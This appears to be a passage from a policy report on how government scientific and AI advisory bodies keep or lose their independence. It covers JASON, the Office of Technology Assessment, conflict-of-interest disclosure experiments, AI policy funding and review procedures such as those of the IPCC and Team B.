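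JASON's management chooses its members, whereas the Pentagon itself chooses most of its other outside scientific advisers, many of whom come from the defence industry. JASON members can stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave. In 2004 they earned $850 a day, about a tenth of what they could have made consulting for companies. A member who annoyed the Pentagon would therefore lose little money and still have a university job.

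JASON has several government sponsors and accepts only specific technical questions. It does not advise on policy, so it might tell the army that a weapon cannot work, but not whether to fight a war. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was "like throwing raw meat to a lion". The Pentagon cancelled an electric rail gun for army tanks after JASON found that it could not be made small enough. JASON also helped stop a new nuclear warhead under George W. Bush.

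These examples come mostly from JASON's members and satisfied sponsors. JASON does not formally track what happens to its advice, and half to three quarters of its studies are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how often its advice is right.

### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

One JASON study that is now public dates from the Vietnam War. In early 1966, some JASON members heard a senior officer with access to President Johnson suggest that American forces "toss in a nuke from time to time". Dyson (2003) recalls in *What is JASON?* that they couldn't tell whether he was joking and decided to do a study in case he wasn't.

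Four scientists produced *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) with a total of three months' work. They considered only military consequences and left out moral judgments, which made the report harder for generals to dismiss. The report found that the main difficulty was locating the enemy. In one exercise, a slow observation plane spotted only 31 percent of 72 targets. Nuclear weapons could block forest trails by knocking down trees, but the enemy could reopen most of them in about a month, and "a tree can only be blown down once". Replacing the existing bombing of North Vietnam with nuclear strikes would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

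American forces, by contrast, were crowded into 14 bases that made excellent targets. If the Soviet Union or China responded by giving the Viet Cong nuclear weapons, about 100 of these weapons could essentially destroy America's ability to fight in Vietnam. Dyson and colleagues concluded that using nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage and could do the United States great harm.

They also criticized war games, run at RAND and another research organization, that had made nuclear weapons look more useful. The games packed large battles into a few days, so troops were easy to find and hit. The report estimated that if the games had continued longer, the enemy would have retreated into the forest and the war would have reached a stalemate.

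The participants disagreed about what the study achieved. Seymour Deitchman, a defence official who worked with JASON that summer, believed it had the desired effect, because he heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons after he returned to the Pentagon that autumn. Dyson remembered no official reaction at all. In *An Insider's Account*, Deitchman's interviewer points out that the head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked about nuclear options again in February 1968, during the siege of the American base at Khe Sanh. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article defending the group, quotes Deitchman's view but not Dyson's. The study did JASON no harm, but there is little evidence that it changed policy.

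### The electronic barrier

JASON worked on two other questions that summer, after Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed that its help would be welcome. One was whether the bombing was working. JASON reported that the figures for enemy casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to show whether the United States had a winning strategy. Deitchman recalls John McNaughton, one of McNamara's senior aides, complaining, in effect, that JASON had not proved the strategy was working.

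The other question was whether an electronic barrier could stop supplies from reaching South Vietnam. Sensors would detect people and trucks on the trails, and aircraft would attack them. McNamara was already frustrated with the bombing and liked the idea. He went ahead, although by Deitchman's account the scientists had told him it had about a one in twenty chance of success.

The sensors helped defend Khe Sanh in 1968, according to Deitchman, but supplies kept reaching the South until the war ended. JASON had been honest about the odds, but McNamara acted on the part of its work that gave him something new to try. When advisers offer a hopeful plan along with bad news, clients are likely to spend more time on the plan.

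### Two attempts to cut off JASON

In March 2002, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its contract with JASON. DARPA had told JASON to accept three new members, and JASON refused because the candidates did not meet its standards. According to the Nautilus Institute, JASON received $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from other agencies. The other agencies paid through DARPA's contract, so losing it could have closed the group. The office above DARPA gave JASON a new contract in June.

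That office's successor decided in March 2019 not to renew the contract. The public learned of this at a House hearing on April 9 (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). The Pentagon said ending the contract made "economic sense", but JASON cost about $7 million a year, or 0.001 percent of the defence budget. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reported that the department might still ask the group for advice.

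The agency in charge of nuclear weapons needed JASON to finish three studies, and two weeks later it agreed to keep the group going until January. In December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON under a different office, FAS (2019) reported. U.S. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019) said legislators expected a single agreement to cover many studies. This is efficient, but one office could again interrupt all the studies by ending the agreement. According to FAS, the Pentagon requested no money for JASON for the 2021 fiscal year, and the House added $3 million.

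JASON's 2002 dispute was over who would choose its members. Nobody has shown that a particular report caused the 2019 decision to drop it, and the Pentagon's stated reason is weak. In both years JASON survived because someone other than the office that had dropped it wanted its advice. It might not have survived if it had worked only for DARPA.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because legislators had to rely on the executive branch for advice about that branch's own programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes a governing board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, and the office's director as a non-voting member.

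Committee chairs, the board, and the director could request a study, but a committee's senior minority member had to go through the chair. The majority party therefore had more influence over which questions were studied, even though the parties had equal control of the board.

The office relied heavily on outside experts. For each major report it set up an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including representatives of industry, labour and consumers. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might review a draft. The director then sent the board the final draft with a memo listing the main criticisms and the office's replies. Each report took one to two years and cost about $500,000, according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

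OTA set out options with their advantages and drawbacks but recommended none. In Pielke's terms, this made it an honest broker. It also published most of its work, so legislators and journalists could check quotations against the original.

### The attack on the 1984 missile defence paper

The office's worst dispute was over a paper that skipped most of these steps. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against nuclear missiles that might use lasers and other beam weapons in space. OTA hired the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, to study the idea. While he was working, a Republican and a Democratic senator asked OTA to publish his findings, according to the preface to *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984).

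Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was so unlikely that neither the public nor the government should count on it. In June 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, alleging "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Critics also said the paper revealed secrets. Carter and an OTA manager had asked an army official to check it but had not obtained formal clearance.

OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts. They were the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent, the former senior Pentagon official William Perry, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They praised the paper and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it, and he kept it in print.

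Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, but gave evidence only for Townes. His criticism of the office's procedure was stronger. Carter's paper was a background paper, which the board did not have to approve. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that Gibbons could spend without the board's permission. Many people still quoted it as the office's official verdict.

Warner's proposal to print the Pentagon's comments with the paper was reasonable, because readers could have compared the arguments. But Warner also proposed letting an advisory panel veto a report, which would have allowed a few members to suppress findings they disliked.

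The office later published full assessments of missile defence. The office's list of the advisory panel for the 1985 report includes Carter, an executive from Bell Labs and a manager from one of the government's weapons laboratories. Guyford Stever, who had taken over PSAC's duties in 1973, chaired the panel. In 1988 the office reported that it would take several more years of research to learn whether the proposed beam weapons were feasible, and that dependable software would be very hard to develop because nobody could test it realistically.

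This was more cautious than Carter's paper but hardly more encouraging. That year, Senator Jesse Helms still accused the office of being "obsessed" with proving Reagan wrong. Better procedures gave fair-minded readers more reason to trust the office but could not satisfy a critic who objected to its conclusion. Reagan and his immediate successors never deployed the beam weapons Carter had studied.

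### Why Congress closed the office

The dispute did not immediately reduce the office's budget, which rose from about $14.8 million in 1984 to a peak of $21.3 million in 1995, though adjusted for inflation it peaked in 1992. Republicans controlled the Senate until January 1987, so they could have pressed for deep cuts while the argument over Carter's paper was still recent.

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress, promising to shrink the government. Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy* gives the closing date as September 29, 1995. Politicians and scholars have offered several explanations:

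| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Other bodies did the same work | Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, said the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could take over | The accounting office did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002 |
| Reports came too late | Major studies took one to two years, and a former Republican committee chair said they often missed the decision | The office also gave quick briefings and testimony |
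| The office was biased | Conservatives had complained since the late 1970s, especially about missile defence | Packard said the office had "done a good job", and some prominent Republicans tried to save its work |
| It was an easy cut | New leaders wanted savings in Congress's own budget, and critics said that the office served few members beyond its board | Its budget was too small to matter much |

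The last explanation is the most plausible, but only in combination with the others.

A small saving can appeal to politicians who want to show that they are cutting their own costs first, and an office with a reputation for bias and few devoted users is convenient to cut. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written as the closure approached, notes that critics were repeating concerns raised before the office existed.

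Republicans were divided. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of the analysts to the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million. Henry Hyde, another senior Republican, supported him. The House adopted a transfer, but a Senate committee objected that it would harm the Research Service, and the transfer never became law.

The missile defence paper probably contributed to the closure by strengthening the office's reputation for bias. But the closure came eleven years later, and no public evidence shows that Congress would have kept the office if Carter had never written the paper.

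### What Congress uses now

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left out the money. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (Harvard Ash Center, 2024) covers later proposals for a similar body.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, does the work closest to that of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, while OTA published about 750 reports and papers of all kinds in its 23 years. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. The Congressional Research Service answers legislators' questions, and Congress can also commission the National Academies,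 whose studies usually recommend a policy instead of laying out options.

### Whether unwelcome advice was fatal

A body that is accurate enough to offend its client may not survive to advise it again. If this often happens, governments will end up with timid advisers even if nobody sets out to choose them. The three bodies differed in how exposed they were:

| | PSAC | JASON | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
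| Funding | White House budget | Several agencies, mostly through one contract | Annual vote in Congress |
| Appointment | The president chose members | The group chooses its own members | A board split evenly between the parties chose the director |
| Secrecy | Confidential advice | At least half of studies classified | Mostly public, with exceptions for security |
| Publication | The president decided | Some unclassified reports | Routine |
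| Who could end it | The president | The contracting office, unless another stepped in | A majority in Congress |

PSAC fits the theory best. Its members offended their only client, and he abolished the committee. But he had tolerated disagreement in private, and hearing it in public seems to have angered him. JASON is evidence against the theory, because it has survived decades of criticizing its sponsors' projects. OTA is a mixed case. Carter's paper mainly offended the Pentagon, which was not the office's client and could not close it. The office closed only after control of Congress changed, and for several reasons.

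JASON's independence in choosing its members helped it stay candid, but it was other sponsors and Congress that protected its funding. OTA's balanced board gave both parties a say but could not protect the office from a majority that wanted to save money. Publishing reports made OTA easier to check, but also gave its opponents more to quote.

Three cases cannot show how often candid advice leads to an advisory body's closure, especially since historians remember these bodies partly for their quarrels. An adviser that quietly drops a damaging finding to keep a contract leaves no quarrel to study, so survival is poor evidence of honesty. JASON has better evidence, because its sponsors abandoned some weapons on its advice. An adviser that has lasted for decades without any such example may have had unusually sensible clients, or it may have learned to withhold unwelcome findings.

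## Rules on money, appointments and disclosure

A government may never learn that an adviser has withheld an unwelcome finding. It can more easily find out who pays the adviser and who chose the members of a committee, so most rules against capture deal with money and appointments. Some rules make advisers disclose their interests, some open committees to the public, and others exclude certain people or funders. Most were designed for people who stand to gain financially, and they work less well on a foundation that has no financial stake and only wants governments to share its fears.

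### What American think tanks must disclose

Most American think tanks are charities. They name their large donors in their annual tax returns, but the public versions omit those names. Private foundations have to publish the grants they make, so readers can trace some of the money through those records. Individuals don't have to publish their gifts, and they can also give anonymously through an account manager, as some of the Horizon Institute's donors do.

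Many think tanks volunteer little about their funding. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that 35 percent of the North American think tanks in its survey disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa. It also cites a study in which 18 of the top 50 American think tanks disclosed nothing about their funding. A larger group disclosed only part of it, for example by leaving out amounts or listing donors as anonymous.

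The main bills before Congress concern foreign money. One would make charities disclose gifts above $10,000 from foreign governments and political parties (*Gooden Introduces Bill to Expose Foreign Influence in U.S. Think Tanks, Nonprofits*, a release from the Texas Republican's office). The broader Foreign Funding Transparency Act would make tax-exempt groups with at least $200,000 in annual receipts or $500,000 in assets report their total gifts from foreign nationals, with separate figures for each "foreign country of concern" (EY's *House Ways and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization transparency*, 2026). The House Ways and Means Committee approved it in July 2026 by 23 votes to 18, along party lines (PwC's *Tax exempt org transparency and foreign influence bills advanced*).

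Neither bill would reveal that Good Ventures or OpenAI was paying an adviser, because both donors are American. A direct gift from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, would count under the second bill, but the public would see only a total. A Quincy Institute brief proposes a wider law covering corporations, the US government and foreign governments that give more than $10,000. That law would cover OpenAI, but not private foundations or AI company employees who give their own money.

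Wider disclosure has drawbacks. In *Balancing Act*, a brief for the Philanthropy Roundtable, Osmulski (2026) warns that new reporting rules could weaken free speech and donor privacy. Donors to unpopular causes sometimes have good reason to fear harassment, and in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to report their major donors to the state. A companion to the July bill would heavily tax charities that give to political committees or advocacy groups within two years of receiving a foreign gift. Independent Sector objects in *House committee advances nonprofit bills in partisan markup* that a single foreign donation could keep a charity out of any lobbying coalition.

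Congress could avoid much of this with a narrower rule. An organization that testified to a committee or drafted text for an agency would have to name whoever paid for that work, whether a company, a foundation or an individual, but could keep its other donors private.

### The child-safety coalition

An organization can disclose its funder in a public filing that the people who need to know never see. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, dropped their competing California ballot measures on chatbots and children and backed a joint one (KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a campaign form signed that month, lists a committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, that has "sponsored by OpenAI" in its name.

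The coalition asked child-safety groups around the country to endorse policy proposals that closely resembled legislation OpenAI was backing. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, summarizes the San Francisco Standard's interviews with organizers, who said they had seen no sign that OpenAI was behind the request. At least two groups withdrew their support. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report for the pledge and notes that others have described the coalition as entirely funded by OpenAI.

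OpenAI had a direct stake in the policy. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and other groups asked the company to withdraw the ballot measure, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT.

A legislator who saw the endorsements could have mistaken them for a campaign that child-safety groups had started themselves. The groups presumably agreed with what they endorsed, but a company had organized their support. A simple rule could fix this by requiring the sponsor's name on every request for an endorsement and every list of supporters sent to an official. OpenAI itself wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that advocacy groups should "be honest about whom they represent".

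### When disclosure makes advice worse

Even if the coalition had named OpenAI in its emails, the groups would still have had to decide how much to discount what the coalition told them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how well people do this in an experiment with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* gives the full results.

Some students estimated the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They were advised by other students, who had examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers did too, but others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. In one group, a note under the advice disclosed this incentive to the estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average.

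| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

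Disclosure raised the biased advice by another $4.00. The gap between the advice and the estimator's guess grew by only about $2.50, and that increase could have been due to chance. Individual guesses were further from the truth under disclosure, although their average was almost exactly right because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice raised their guesses.

Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected the estimators to apply, or because they felt less guilty once the estimators had been warned in the note. Unlike the minister in the cheap talk model, the estimators knew only the direction of the adviser's bias, not its exact size.

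The researchers then ran a version with 261 people and four houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 when their incentive was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Sunita Sah later repeated the house experiment and also found that advice was more biased with disclosure. She found little or no effect on the listeners' estimates, but in her data pooled with the original study's, listeners earned less money under disclosure.

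### When disclosure helps

Those advisers could not refuse the incentive, whereas a think tank can usually refuse a gift. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, gave advisers that choice. When they could keep a biased incentive secret, 63 percent accepted it, compared with 33 percent of those who would have to disclose it. With disclosure required, the share of listeners who got the answer right rose from 14 to 35 percent. In another experiment, voluntary disclosure reduced acceptance almost as much as compulsory disclosure, but the researchers made sure listeners knew when an adviser had chosen to disclose nothing.

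Disclosure may therefore work mainly by deterring people from taking money they would be embarrassed to disclose. That could influence an evaluator deciding whether to accept a developer's donation. It would have less effect on a congressional fellow, who cannot change who funds the fellowship.

In separate studies, Sah found that disclosure typically made professional financial and medical advisers less biased, apparently by reminding them that clients come first. AI policy advisers come from many professions and have no shared code to remind them of this. Cain and Banker (2020) also warn in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that experiments in which disclosure has good results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas an analyst who sincerely agrees with a funder is much harder to spot.

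Officials can also discount advice too much when the adviser discloses a conflict. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found in six experiments that listeners thought worse of advisers who disclosed a conflict, even when the advice was good and listeners had enough information to judge it. A ministry could reject a sound safety report for the same reason.

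Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews laws that make drug companies disclose what they pay doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drug. The national law hardly changed average payments, but the money became concentrated in larger payments to fewer doctors. If AI donors responded in the same way, disclosure would make a few brokers more dependent on them.

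### The commission on AI and national security

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires more of committees that advise the executive branch. These committees must announce their meetings, open them to the public and release their records, and their members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence tested the Act. Congress created the commission in August 2018 to advise the president and Congress. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, whose companies could gain from more government spending on AI. Two cabinet secretaries and the senior members of six congressional committees appointed the members, so nobody was responsible for balancing the group as a whole.

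In its first year the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, all closed to the public. EPIC sued in September 2019. The government argued that the commission was a federal agency and so could not also be an advisory committee, and that it was exempt because its members were permanent part-time employees. The US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments in June 2020 (*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). The judge noted that Congress had exempted a commission on cyberspace in the same law but had not exempted this one.

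The commission held its first public meeting in July 2020, almost two years in, when much of its thinking was done. It approved its final report the following March. By then, the public had begun to learn from its records how it worked. EPIC's history of the case lists emails from Schmidt and other members, papers from closed working groups, and the fact that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics form.

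It is unclear whether openness changed the advice. The final report recommended risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI, but not the binding limits that EPIC wanted. EPIC is an advocacy group, so its disappointment doesn't show that the companies captured the commission. The released records include a draft report from 2019, which a researcher could compare with the final report to see what changed once the meetings were open.

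The lawsuit did not test the requirement for balance. Courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce it, partly because the Act doesn't say which viewpoints count. An administration can also avoid the Act by consulting one organization instead of a committee, or by using only its own employees. So the Act would probably not have opened to the public RAND's work on the 2023 executive order, or the informal reports that staff at the US government's AI testing centre reportedly gave the White House.

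### Keeping people with conflicts out

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, follow a separate part of the Act that Congress added in 1997. Someone with a conflict of interest cannot serve on an Academies committee unless the conflict is unavoidable and the Academies disclose it publicly. The Academies also publish the names of proposed members and invite comments. Their policy distinguishes conflicts, usually financial interests that the committee's work could directly affect, from bias, a strong prior view. They usually address bias by also appointing someone who disagrees.

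Recusal is narrower, because the person keeps the job but stays out of certain decisions. Federal law bars executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and ethics rules generally keep new officials away from a former employer's business for a year. If Collin Burns had stayed as head of the AI testing centre, such rules could have kept him out of tests of Anthropic's models, which are among the most important the centre examines. They might still have let him help write a standard for the whole industry, which could benefit Anthropic more than one favourable test.

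Some evidence on recusal comes from medicine. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied votes by committees that advise the US drug regulator. Without the members with conflicts of interest, most votes would have been less favourable to the drug under review, but the majority in each vote would still have been on the same side.

RAND runs several federally funded research and development centres, including one for the Air Force. Federal rules require these centres to be objective and free of organizational conflicts of interest, and forbid them to compete with companies for ordinary federal contracts. In return, the centres get access to sensitive government and company data and agreements of up to five years, which the sponsoring agency can renew after a review. Because a centre cannot bid to build a weapon, it has less reason to recommend one. A similar centre for AI might persuade developers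 to share secrets that they would not give a competitor.

These rules do little about a centre's dependence on the agency that pays it. They also cover the centres rather than all of RAND, and most of the Open Philanthropy gifts described earlier supported other parts of RAND.

### Limits on funders

A broker can refuse money from the companies it studies, as METR does, but those companies' employees may still give, and the broker may come to depend on one foundation. A cap on each funder's share would limit that dependence directly, but it would greatly reduce funding for AI safety. Donors other than Coefficient Giving gave only about $150 million in 2025. If no group could take more than half its money from one donor, Coefficient Giving could have given at most the same amount, and the other $250 million of its grants would have gone unspent unless other donors gave more. A cap of one third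 would have limited it to $75 million. A government could reduce this loss by applying the cap only to organizations that advise it directly. It would also have to count donors who follow the same adviser as one donor.

Pooled funding breaks the link between individual donors and recipients. AI developers could pay into a fund and let an independent board choose the evaluators, much as carmakers and the US government jointly support the Health Effects Institute. No single developer could then punish an evaluator for a bad report, though the developers together could still threaten to stop paying. Public funding avoids that threat but gives the client control of the budget. Congress was the client of the Office of Technology Assessment and defunded it in 1995.

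Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI policy work, along with stricter transparency and ethics rules. There is little evidence about which arrangement works best. Even in medicine, where researchers have studied conflicts of interest for decades, Graham et al. (2025) call for more evaluation of policies other than disclosure.

### Funders with strong beliefs and no financial stake

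Good Ventures has nothing to sell to the officials its grantees advise, and Moskovitz has promised to give away any profit from Anthropic. Rules written for drug companies would affect a foundation like this unevenly:

| Rule | Effect on a foundation with strong beliefs but no financial stake |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of donors | Names the foundation only if the rule covers private donors |
| Recusal | Rarely applies, because nobody gains financially |
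| Ban on company money | Does not apply, and may make groups more dependent on the foundation |
| Cap on one funder's share | Applies in full |
| Pooled funding | Works if the foundation lets others choose the recipients |
| Balanced membership | Can correct for shared beliefs if whoever appoints the members looks for them |

Medical ethicists are still debating whether beliefs should count as conflicts of interest. Bauer et al. (2025) describe how unmanaged non-financial conflicts could spread misinformation and damage trust in science, but also consider whether the concept of a non-financial conflict is incoherent. Almost anyone who has studied AI risk for years has a strong view of it, so a rule against strong views would mostly exclude people who know the subject. It makes more sense to limit how many of a committee's members have jobs funded by the same foundation, which a government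 can check without asking members about their beliefs.

### When most experts have worked for a developer

Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so most people with experience training them have worked for one of those companies. A rule against appointing their former employees would exclude people who resigned in protest as well as those who hope to return. It could also leave a committee unable to tell when a company's technical excuse is false.

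An adviser's shares in an AI company are easier to deal with than their experience of working there. A government can require the adviser to sell the shares, although that may be difficult if the company is private. It can also wait a year or two before letting a former employee judge the company's models. People with conflicts can explain the technology to a committee without helping to write its conclusions. For example, a former Anthropic engineer could tell the members how the company monitors its models, answer their questions, and leave before they discuss whether the monitoring is good enough.

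## Procedures that check the advice itself

A committee can exclude everyone with a financial interest and still get the science wrong. Other safeguards test the advice itself, whoever paid for it. For example, a government can send a draft to outside reviewers, give the same evidence to a rival team, or compare an adviser's past forecasts with what happened. People have tried all of these, and some worked much better than others.

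### How a glacier error survived review

More than a thousand volunteer scientists write and review the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that reports to 194 governments. Its 2007 assessment gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. This was badly wrong. The writers had taken the date from a report by the conservation group WWF that had not been peer-reviewed.

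After the error became public in 2010, the UN and the IPCC asked a council of national science academies to review the panel's procedures. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) traces the mistake through reviewers' comments and the writers' replies, all of which the IPCC had kept. Six experts reviewed the passage in the first draft, and none objected. On the second draft, one reviewer noticed that the glaciers disappeared by 2035 in one sentence but still covered 100,000 square kilometres that year in the next. The writers noted, "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer cited research on growing glaciers in the western Himalaya, and the writers replied that they couldn't get hold of it. India's government asked for a reference to support the "very drastic" conclusion in the draft summary. The writers rewrote the summary, but the date stayed in the full report.

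Reviewers had found good reasons to check the claim, but nobody made the writers do so. The assessment drew 90,000 comments, the schedule was tight, and the writers had the final say. Review editors were supposed to make sure the writers dealt with serious objections, but the scientists in charge of the report chose those editors, so the review was not truly independent.

The council recommended that review editors list the most important objections and that writers answer those in detail. It also found that some claims labelled "high confidence" in the volume on the effects of climate change had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute. A Dutch government agency observed that the volume's summary emphasized harm more than the full text did, but the agency found no error that undermined the assessment's key findings.

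Even diligent reviewers miss many errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each paper they sent to a medical journal's reviewers, who found about three per paper on average. Outside review is still worthwhile, but a government should ask to see the reviewers' objections and the replies to them, as well as the reviewers' names.

### The International AI Safety Report

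Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, in meetings that often end with an all-night session. Countries with large delegations can wear the others down. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids this because Bengio and colleagues have the final say, and government-nominated advisers give only technical feedback.

A government therefore can't dilute a finding in late-night negotiations, but it also doesn't commit itself to the result. According to Bengio, the United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version. Britain has closer ties to the report, since its government commissioned the 2026 edition and the secretariat is inside the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

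The rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and allow them to record dissent they cannot resolve. The interim edition of May 2024 printed an objection from Ireland's nominee, who feared that its language made the future look bleak whatever anyone did. Readers would have missed this useful warning about framing if the report had printed only the points everyone agreed on.

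Bengio has often warned of catastrophe, so a sceptic may wonder how his team handled other objections. The team could address this by publishing every comment with the writers' reply, as the IPCC does. It could also invite an outside audit like the InterAcademy Council's audit of the IPCC. Those auditors criticized the IPCC even though seven governments and the IPCC's two parent bodies helped pay for the audit.

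AI changes too quickly for an annual report to stay current. About three months before the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued a shorter update to the *International AI Safety Report*, with the advisory panel in the same role. Shorter updates get new evidence to officials sooner, but reviewers have less time to find mistakes.

### Team B

Unlike a reviewer, who comments on someone else's draft, a rival team writes its own from the same evidence. In August 1975 a board of outside advisers told President Ford that official estimates were underrating Soviet nuclear forces. The board was right about past estimates. The official 1964 forecast for mid-1970 was 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles, but the actual number was 1,371, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

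The CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to an experiment in 1976. Three outside groups received the same intelligence as the government's analysts. Two worked on technical questions about missile accuracy and air defences. The third studied what Soviet leaders wanted, and it is the one people usually mean by Team B. Garthoff compared its claims with what historians later learned:

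| Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile missile defence system | It never did |
| Its military effort was growing ever faster | Its leaders had just cut back the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |
| Within ten years it might expect to be strong enough to challenge the West directly | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for disarmament |

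Garthoff had once worked on the official estimates, so he had some reason to defend them. But the bomber figures do not depend on his opinion, and he also lists many official errors, including overestimates from the same period as Team B's.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) explained why the third group added so little, though it did not judge who was right about the Soviet Union. The group represented only one part of the range of expert opinion, so the outcome was "predetermined". The government sent fairly junior analysts to debate its prestigious members, and someone leaked one-sided accounts to the press. The two technical groups and the official analysts listened to each other, and the committee thought these groups had made a constructive contribution.

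Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that American analysts have kept some of the bad habits that Team B identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation. This may be true, but a team can correctly identify its rival's bad habits and still produce worse forecasts.

A government could try this with AI by giving the same test records for a model to two teams, one chosen by people worried about the model and the other by people who doubt the danger. Both teams would estimate how likely the model was to help a novice finish a particular laboratory task. They would probably learn more from each other this way than by arguing about whether AI developers could be trusted, which is closer to the question Team B had.

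### An inquiry into expert testimony

A professional society can also judge the experts. After the Senate's 1969 debate on the Safeguard missile defence system, Albert Wohlstetter, who had supported it, asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine his opponents' testimony. Operations research is the mathematical study of how to run complex operations, including military ones.

One dispute was over what share of American Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet surprise attack. Wohlstetter put it at about 5 percent, while George Rathjens of MIT had calculated 25 percent. In 1971 the society's committee praised Wohlstetter's work and criticized Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions. The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971) reports that the committee called some testimony "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error". Rathjens and two colleagues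 answered with a 26-page statement.

The inquiry's main weakness was that the society examined almost nothing but the danger to the missiles, which was Wohlstetter's strongest ground. His opponents had mainly argued that Safeguard would not work. The Federation of American Scientists' *ORSA Goes Political* (1971) pointed out that the government needed to show both that the missiles were in danger and that Safeguard could protect them. Doty's *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972) noted that the dispute assumed an attack by about 500 large Soviet missiles. The United States would not have needed Safeguard against many fewer missiles, and many more would have overwhelmed it.

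The procedure was also unfair. Wohlstetter belonged to the society, but none of the six people it criticized did, and at least one of them heard about the inquiry only when he received the report. Five of the 12 council members objected to the society acting like a court. In *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters, Richard Garwin complained that the inquiry had ignored a plain misstatement by the government's side. A Pentagon official had told senators that he discussed Safeguard with the president's science advisers before the decision, but he actually did so three days after Nixon announced it.

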